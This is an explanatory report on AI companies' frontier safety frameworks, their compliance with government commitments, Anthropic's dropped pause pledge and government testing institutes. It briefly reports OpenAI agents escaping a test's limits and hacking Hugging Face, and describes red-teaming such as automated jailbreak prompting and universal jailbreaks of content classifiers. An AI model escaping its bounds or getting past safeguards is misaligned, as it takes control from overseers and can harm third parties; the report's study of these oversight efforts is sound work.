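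Publishing a framework did not always mean keeping the promise. Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged that ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfil every part of it (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Mistral AI, a company on METR's list without a framework, is French, and the French government co-chaired the summit that served as the deadline.

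### How a safety framework works: Microsoft's example

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides a good framework into four parts: finding risks, measuring them, reducing them and deciding who is responsible. The second and third parts depend on pairs of conditions. If a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of danger, the developer's safeguards must reach a matching level of strength, and the developer should stop until they do.

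Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example. The company first chose three model abilities to track: giving significant help to someone making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, giving significant help to someone planning highly destructive cyberattacks, and carrying out expert-level tasks on its own, including AI research.

Testing for these abilities is expensive, so Microsoft begins with a cheaper screening of its most advanced models. The company gives them standard tests of general skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, on the theory that a model needs these skills before it can be dangerous. The tests have to be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%. In the 2025 version, the screening covered any model that Microsoft expected to have frontier abilities or trained with more than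 10^26 arithmetic operations. Microsoft ran the screening during the main stage of training, at the end of it and before release, and repeated it at least every six months.

A model that does well enough in the screening goes on to a deeper assessment. Testers try to bring out its full abilities, for example by giving it extra training or connecting it to tools, because a casual test could miss abilities that a determined attacker would find. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each tracked ability.

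Microsoft would rate a new model "high" if testers found that it gave someone with a science degree meaningful help in making and using a known chemical weapon. It would rate the model "medium" if the model gave only some help, and only to someone with PhD-level expertise. Microsoft may release low- and medium-rated models with appropriate safeguards, but a high-rated model needs further review and stronger protection before release.

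To guard against theft, Microsoft encrypts the weights of a high-rated model, limits who can access them, and hires or assigns people to try to steal them. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors for abuse, and may release the model to a small group of trusted users first. Microsoft then retests the model and continues this work until the rating falls to medium or low. It has promised to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough. Its plans for critical-rated models were less definite because it thought the necessary security methods needed more work.

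The executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff give them the test results and a recommendation, in which they must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model safely. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

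A Microsoft executive would find the screening rules, which give dates and numbers, much easier to apply than the danger ratings, which depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". When rating a model, assessors may consider how much it adds to the tools already available, including other companies' openly released models. The same model could therefore seem less risky after a competitor releases a similar one. Stelling and colleagues, who found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, warned that this could gradually weaken standards across the industry.

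A year later, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added two abilities to the list, escaping human control and manipulating people at scale. Microsoft now also runs the initial screening after the later stages of training, but it no longer promises to repeat the deeper assessment every six months and does so only when a model's risks have materially changed.

### What the twelve frameworks have in common

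METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, checks the 12 published frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people use the model | 12 | None |
| Ways of holding the company accountable | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
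| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The elements that all 12 frameworks share are the ones least likely to delay a product. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have frameworks that contain all nine elements. They are also the only companies whose frameworks include conditions for halting both development and deployment, although every signatory promised in Seoul to halt either if necessary.

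METR counted whether an element was present, even if the company committed to little. For example, it credited both Naver and Anthropic with an update policy. Naver wrote only that it would continuously revise its framework to keep up with a changing environment. Anthropic's May 2025 version required the chief executive and a designated safety officer to propose any change, the board to approve it, and the company to publish the new text and a record of the differences before the change took effect. METR also credited xAI with thresholds that the company said it "may utilize".

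The companies also chose to address different dangers. All the frameworks except Cohere's cover biological or chemical weapons. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, focused mainly on risks such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Its customers have good reason to worry about these, but the Seoul signatories had promised frameworks "focused on severe risks".

METR's total was still 12 in December 2025, though it depends on the definition, and counting IBM's and Samsung's documents would make it 14. Since then, several of the same companies have replaced or expanded their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight numbered versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy before the current version 3.4, four of them from February to May 2026. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns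 on AI risk, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached.

### China's AI Safety Commitments

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organizers had approached others beforehand. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed a separate set of promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, so by then most of the companies making powerful generative models had signed one document or the other.

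The Chinese and Seoul texts both commit companies to attack their own models in search of severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that Seoul probably inspired the Chinese version directly. He thinks Chinese officials often launch a domestic version of an international idea first, because policies need Chinese roots to be legitimate at home.

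Signatories of the Chinese text, however, did not have to name intolerable risks or say what they would do if a model reached them, which is the central idea of the Seoul commitments. They made more detailed promises on data security and infrastructure, and a specific one on open-source models, which matter more to Chinese developers. Singer suggests that firm limits may have seemed too restrictive to a government trying to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

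The Chinese government was also more closely connected to its companies' promises. The alliance that organized the pledge works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and its earlier work had led to rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore had good reason to expect regulation similar to the pledge. The 2024 signatories also promised safety assessments before release, which the law already required of many of them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out that since August 2023 Chinese rules have required security assessments before the release of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilize people.

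The organizers updated the commitments in July 2025, and five more companies signed. The new text called for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. They also cite a report that DeepSeek had tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but had not published the results. Two organizations outside the big companies, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, produced the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework, a template released in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" that trigger extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

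Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text in Paris and publish frameworks. Two signed, but METR's list still includes no framework from either.

### Did the summits prompt the frameworks?

The most obvious objection is that the leading companies had already started, so the Seoul summit can't have caused Anthropic's framework or OpenAI's. In the UK government's press release for the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East agree safety commitments*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju mentioned the framework her company had "adopted last year". Officials wrote in the same release that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

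The Bletchley request probably didn't cause Anthropic's policy either. The policy came out in the same month as the request, and Anthropic would have needed time to write it. The British list also looks more like it was based on METR's and Anthropic's approach than the reverse. The request's effect on OpenAI and Google DeepMind is less clear. In October 2023 both told the British government that they were working on a policy. OpenAI published one within two months, apparently the same policy under a new name, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. The request may have hurried them, since each company lost points in a public comparison for having an unfinished policy, but they might have published at about the same time without it.

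The evidence is much stronger for companies that published later. Meta and Microsoft answered the British request in 2023 without having a scaling policy, and 15 months later both published frameworks within a week of the Paris deadline. No law required them to at the time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for such frameworks, came out in July 2025, and California adopted its law that September. Companies could see European rules coming, which may have made the work seem more worthwhile, but that doesn't explain why Meta and Microsoft finished in the same week of February.

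Microsoft wrote that its 2025 framework "has its genesis" in the Seoul commitments. Companies have reasons to flatter governments, but the dates and contents support this claim. Microsoft's 2023 answer referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy on capability scaling. The 2025 framework had Microsoft's own tracked abilities, risk ratings, safeguards and conditions for pausing, which correspond closely to the first four paragraphs of the Seoul text.

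A match with the Seoul text is weaker evidence of the summit's influence than it appears, though, because the text drew on existing practice. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all three already included capability thresholds and conditions for halting work. A company that copied one of them would have come close to meeting the Seoul requirements without reading the text. The summits seem to have done more to spread safety frameworks than to invent them, and the deadline was probably the most useful part.

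METR describes IBM's and Samsung's documents as responses to the Seoul commitments, so the commitments did lead both companies to publish something. But the deadline had limited influence on what they wrote. IBM described governance it already had, and Samsung wrote about AI that runs on devices such as phones. Cohere's framework had a suitable title but also lacked capability thresholds.

By 2026, the law was part of the reason companies kept their frameworks up to date. California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026. Microsoft still credits the Seoul commitments in its current version, but it now screens any model covered by the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York, instead of using a threshold of 10^26 operations.

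## Have companies kept the promises they made to governments?

Companies have only partly kept most of their promises to governments. The largest developers have usually done more than the smaller signatories. Companies have been much better at describing what their models can do than at publishing safety tests or showing that they protect their models from theft. Several have since weakened their promises. Almost everything outsiders know about compliance comes from documents the companies chose to publish.

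### The White House commitments of 2023

The most detailed evidence concerns promises that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, which are separate from the White House accord of 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

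The signatories made eight commitments. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

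Wang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text the companies had signed. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence that it had met the indicator. The researchers accepted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

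The average score was 53%, although the journal abstract by Wang and colleagues gives 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, but Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher than those that signed in September (69% against 45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. A high score may therefore reflect practices that a company had before it signed.

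Every signatory had promised to report its models' capabilities and safety evaluations. All 16 companies described capabilities, which helps to sell the models, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US testing institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

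The abstract gives an average score of 17% for protecting model weights, but the body of the paper gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the detailed results give it full marks. Either way, most signatories had published nothing to show they kept this promise.

Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, but that figure is inflated because half the companies did not make audio or visual models and the researchers gave them the points by default. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

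### How one company's score adds up

Anthropic's score of 80% shows how these judgements work in practice.

| Commitment | Points | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | Tested models internally and with outside experts, across the required dangers |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | Belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and gave the US testing institute access to new models |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | Described its security measures and a programme against insider threats, but no specific limit on who could access the weights |
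| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 of 2 | Ran an invitation-only reward programme that covered its AI systems |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | Made no audio or visual models, so received the points by default |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | Published its model's abilities, limits, intended uses and safety results |
| Researching risks to society | 2 of 4 | Did safety research and reported child abuse material, but showed no work on privacy and no evidence of empowering its trust and safety team |
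| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | Offered courses on using its Claude models, but did not aim them at students or workers |
| Total | 24 of 30 | |

Without the four default points, Anthropic would have 20 of 26, or 77%. Some other scoring decisions could have gone differently. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system, but the researchers gave it no point for public understanding because the exercise did not teach people about AI. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues questioned whether promises as vague as "protecting children" mean much. A gap of one or two points between companies therefore means little, but the gap between OpenAI's 25 points and Apple's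 four is too large for scoring decisions to explain.

### The Seoul deadline and the quality of the frameworks

By February 2025, six of the 16 original Seoul signatories had kept their whole promise, four had kept part of it and six had fallen short, according to a Midas Project review reported in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

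The Midas Project also graded the companies' policies, and even those that had complied scored poorly. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F, according to the press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy. The reviewers thought every company's risk thresholds were vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. Meta published its framework on time but was among the companies that had not fulfilled every part of their promises.

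Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, seven of which had signed in Seoul. Two of the seven, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had no published framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Anthropic told the institute that it had put most of its framework into practice, and the index lists Meta in the same category. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on theirs.

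A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company earned more for writing that it would do something than for writing that it might. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

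A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%. Most companies could therefore triple their scores by copying their peers. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best existing practices would earn 75% but the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. In other weak areas, companies had no good example to copy. No company scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it was willing to accept, since most relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

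Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored only whether a framework contained a commitment, so a company could do well by setting a clear threshold that was far too high. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, which is a reason to treat that result with some caution.

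The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that governments commissioned, noted that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, but it did not grade the companies.

### Why the same company can score 80% and 34%

The median score of 18% is measured against SaferAI's criteria, which no signatory had promised to meet, so it does not mean that companies broke 82% of their promises. The table puts the scores side by side to show that they measure different things. A dash means that the company had not signed, had no framework or was not assessed.

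| Company | White House promises: Wang and colleagues | Safety framework: Stelling and colleagues | Overall safety practice: Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |
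| Mistral | – | – | F |

Wang and colleagues gave a full point for the minimum that could reasonably count as keeping a promise, while Stelling and colleagues compared the text of a framework with what a nuclear operator or an airline might have to write. These differences in method explain why Meta can score slightly higher than Google DeepMind for its framework, which describes possible disasters in more detail and uses less discretionary wording, but score much lower in assessments that also count safety research and model cards.

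The Future of Life Institute's grades, from July 2026, are the newest and broadest. Seven outside experts reviewed 37 indicators, including harm to users, military work and protection for whistleblowers, and could weight them as they chose. Much of what they reviewed has little to do with promises to governments. The institute relied mainly on public information up to 3 June 2026 and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It could not verify what the companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

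Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, because businesses that use such models can add their own safety controls. The complaint may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

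### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published no model card or other account of its safety tests. TIME reported that within days Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said the company had already run safety tests but considered the release "experimental", and would publish a model card at the full launch.

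Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and replaced it on 28 April with a 17-page document. By then the company had found that the model was significantly better than its predecessors in areas such as hacking, though not yet dangerous. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

The main dispute became who had tested the model. Fortune (2025) asked in April whether the British or American testing institute had examined it, and Google's spokesperson did not answer. In July the government was asked in a written parliamentary question whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The technology minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a page that republishes parliamentary records. Clark also said the AI Security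 Institute was talking to all the major developers, and welcomed a recent Google framework on deception by AI models, but did not say whether Google had complied.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". It now has 63 signatories, including 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. They asked Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say which governments and other outsiders tested each model and when.

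Google denied breaking any promise. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as other testers. But it acknowledged that the UK institute had received the model only after its public release.

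The case that Google broke its Seoul commitments is stronger on disclosure than on risk assessment. Signatories had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so, and its critics have produced no evidence that it had not. Even *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this promise. Signatories had also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google did not do this for five months, even when reporters asked directly.

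The Seoul text sets no deadline for that explanation, so Google can argue that it complied in the end. This seems right on the wording, but an explanation that arrives five months late is of little use to people who have been using the model all that time. The "experimental" label is a worse defence, because a promise to act before deployment means almost nothing if a company can give a model to hundreds of millions of people before it counts as deployed.

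Other developers also published safety reports that were late or lacked detail that year, or published none. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after releasing it. It declined to write one for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider that a frontier model. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI had published no safety report on Grok 4 the month after its release.

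Google appears to have done better with a later model. A parliamentary question from January 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), refers to the company giving the UK institute access to Gemini 3 before release and asks whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their newest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government does not give a running commentary on testing. Ministers are among the few people who could say which companies kept their promises, but they avoided doing so in both answers.

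In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. That September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

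A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic removed that language on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

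Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances. Anthropic would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

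Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a capability threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so the company had an incentive to decide that its models had not crossed it.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all of its public models and some used only internally, and in them the company must explain why it thinks it is right to continue. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It kept its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. By April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of the roadmap goals and had given a trust that helps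 oversee the company the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

Anthropic gave up a security commitment as well as the pause. Its old policy would eventually have required it to protect its model weights well enough to stop a foreign state from stealing them. That level of security is now only a recommendation for the industry.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning their pledges to pause. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

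Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have shown the public and governments that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway would not cause the same alarm. Many companies based their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they may now drop their own commitments to pause without adding any new reports. Williams and Freund are also concerned that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It must have an outsider review a Risk Report only if the model is extraordinarily capable and the company has removed significant parts of the published text. Williams and Freund argue that if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

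Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. The old commitment to pause had an escape clause in a footnote. It originally covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The commitment had therefore never been unconditional, although Anthropic had done little to correct people who thought it was. Williams and Freund would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a promise it would not honour.

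That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it does not settle whether Anthropic kept its word to governments. In Seoul, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, with no exception for when competitors carry on. Signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did at length. It followed the procedure but withdrew one of its most important promises. Anthropic dropped the old rule before ever having to stop under it, so nobody can know whether the company would have complied.

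### Could companies be keeping their promises in private?

A company may keep a promise without telling anyone, in which case a score based on public documents will be too low. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish information about what they had done. Companies also have a good reason to keep some security measures secret. The UK institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, but there was no public confirmation of this until August 2025.

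The detailed scores from Wang and colleagues allow an estimate of how much undisclosed compliance could matter. It is most plausible for red-teaming, information sharing and the protection of model weights, which account for ten of the 30 indicators. Even on the extremely generous assumption that all 16 companies met all ten without disclosing it, the average score would rise from 53% to only 74%, and Apple's from 13% to 43%.

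Nearly half of those missing points are for public reports and for rewards to outsiders who find flaws. Companies can't excuse these failures by citing secrecy, because public reports have to be published and few people will respond to a reward they haven't heard of. Even on model security, at least one company published enough to meet each indicator, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without helping anyone steal their models.

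Scores based on documents can also be too high. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published the month after the model's release.

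If a company publishes no evidence that it kept a promise, independent auditors with access to its internal records could determine whether it did. Anthropic has a third party check once a year whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but this review does not test whether the safeguards work.

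## What do government testing institutes change inside AI companies?

Government testing institutes find weaknesses in AI companies' safeguards, and companies have fixed some of them, sometimes before releasing a model. The institutes' staff can examine unreleased models and the details of their safeguards, so they can check some promises that other outsiders cannot verify from published documents. However, the British and American institutes cannot stop a release themselves, and before a release they see only the models that companies agree to show them.

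### How Bletchley produced a permanent testing body

The British institute began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating, with serious consequences for government, jobs and national security. Sunak recalled the conversation in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star. His government turned its new expert taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit.

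The summit helped the institute get access to models. Scully told Parliament that participating countries would develop their own ability to test AI, "depending on their circumstances". The companies at the summit promised to work with the new British institute so that it could test their frontier models before release, and to work with institutes elsewhere. These promises specified who would do the testing, which the summit's general agreement on testing had not, so each company now had a particular group of officials asking to see its next model.

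Joe Biden's administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in the same month. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024.

Governments at the Seoul summit agreed to connect government testing institutes, and the resulting international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has no authority over companies, but its members share methods and have run joint tests, partly to learn why two institutes can get different results from the same model.

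Other governments have also learned directly from the British institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. China and India have formed similar bodies, though neither was a founding member of the network.

### Why both institutes changed their names

In February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work would not change, which suggests the new name was aimed partly at people outside the institute.

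US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre's new priorities included looking for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems and resisting what the administration considered excessive regulation abroad.

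Officials seem to have removed the word "safety" late in the process. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published five days before the announcement, reported a new name that still included "safety" and a draft press release that kept largely the same responsibilities. MeriTalk, a government technology news service, took Lutnick to mean that the centre would not abandon safety concerns.

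The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its job is still to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new names therefore changed the relationship between the institutes and the companies less than Lutnick's statement might suggest.

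### What happens in a pre-deployment test

Testing depends on voluntary agreements between institutes and developers. In May 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The agreements let the centre evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies.

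The developer then gives the testers access, often more than a customer would have. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes models, documentation, internal tools and details of their safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Testers may also ask the company to switch off some safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry one out if someone gets past the refusal. OpenAI describes British tests in which its cyber classifiers, the programs that block dangerous hacking requests, were disabled so that the institute could measure what the model itself could do.

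It is less clear how much the institutes learn about how companies build their models. The Star reports that British researchers are not told how companies train the top models, but the AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Companies may share some of their methods and keep the rest secret.

The time available for testing also varies. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary access up to 30 days before release, but a company can give an institute less. The British institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. Testers who are short of time or money may underestimate what a model can do. The British institute warned that readers of a model's cyber risk estimate should consider how much computing power the testers used, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*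 (2026).

The institute must do much of its work before the model arrives. Its staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tests three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

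Testers mainly want to know what a model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. The British institute examines whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, influence people's views, copy themselves, carry out AI research and escape human control. Its staff test safeguards by acting like determined attackers. In one session that a New York Times reporter watched, a chatbot refused to help four experts make a biological weapon, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied.

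The testers send their findings to the developer, whose engineers try to fix the problems and report back. The developer then decides whether to release the model. In Britain, it does not need the institute's permission. An institute can advise a developer to wait, and one that ignored a serious warning would put its reputation at great risk. The institute also shares some results with national security agencies, but keeps much of its research from the public.

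### What companies repaired

The clearest case is Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters that screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content. In 2025 the British and American institutes attacked several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which work for many different forbidden requests. According to Burges Salmon's summary of Anthropic's account, the findings led the company to change the system's design and improve particular filters.

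OpenAI worked with the US centre on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI says they did this to find and fix security vulnerabilities. Early access helped the centre's specialists understand how the system was built, and they attacked it after its release in July 2025.

The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI says the model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and bases that judgement partly on a programme of internal and external attacks and repairs. Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks models, said of the companies in general: "They actually strengthen their system with us." But it is unclear how many of the repairs in OpenAI's programme resulted from the institute's work.

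If testers report a particular way around a filter and the company then changes that filter, the report probably prompted the change, although the company's own staff might have found the same weakness later. This is stronger evidence of government influence than a match between a summit text and a company's safety framework. But the accounts of these changes come from companies and institutes, which both have reasons to present the work as a success, and they don't show how many reported problems remain.

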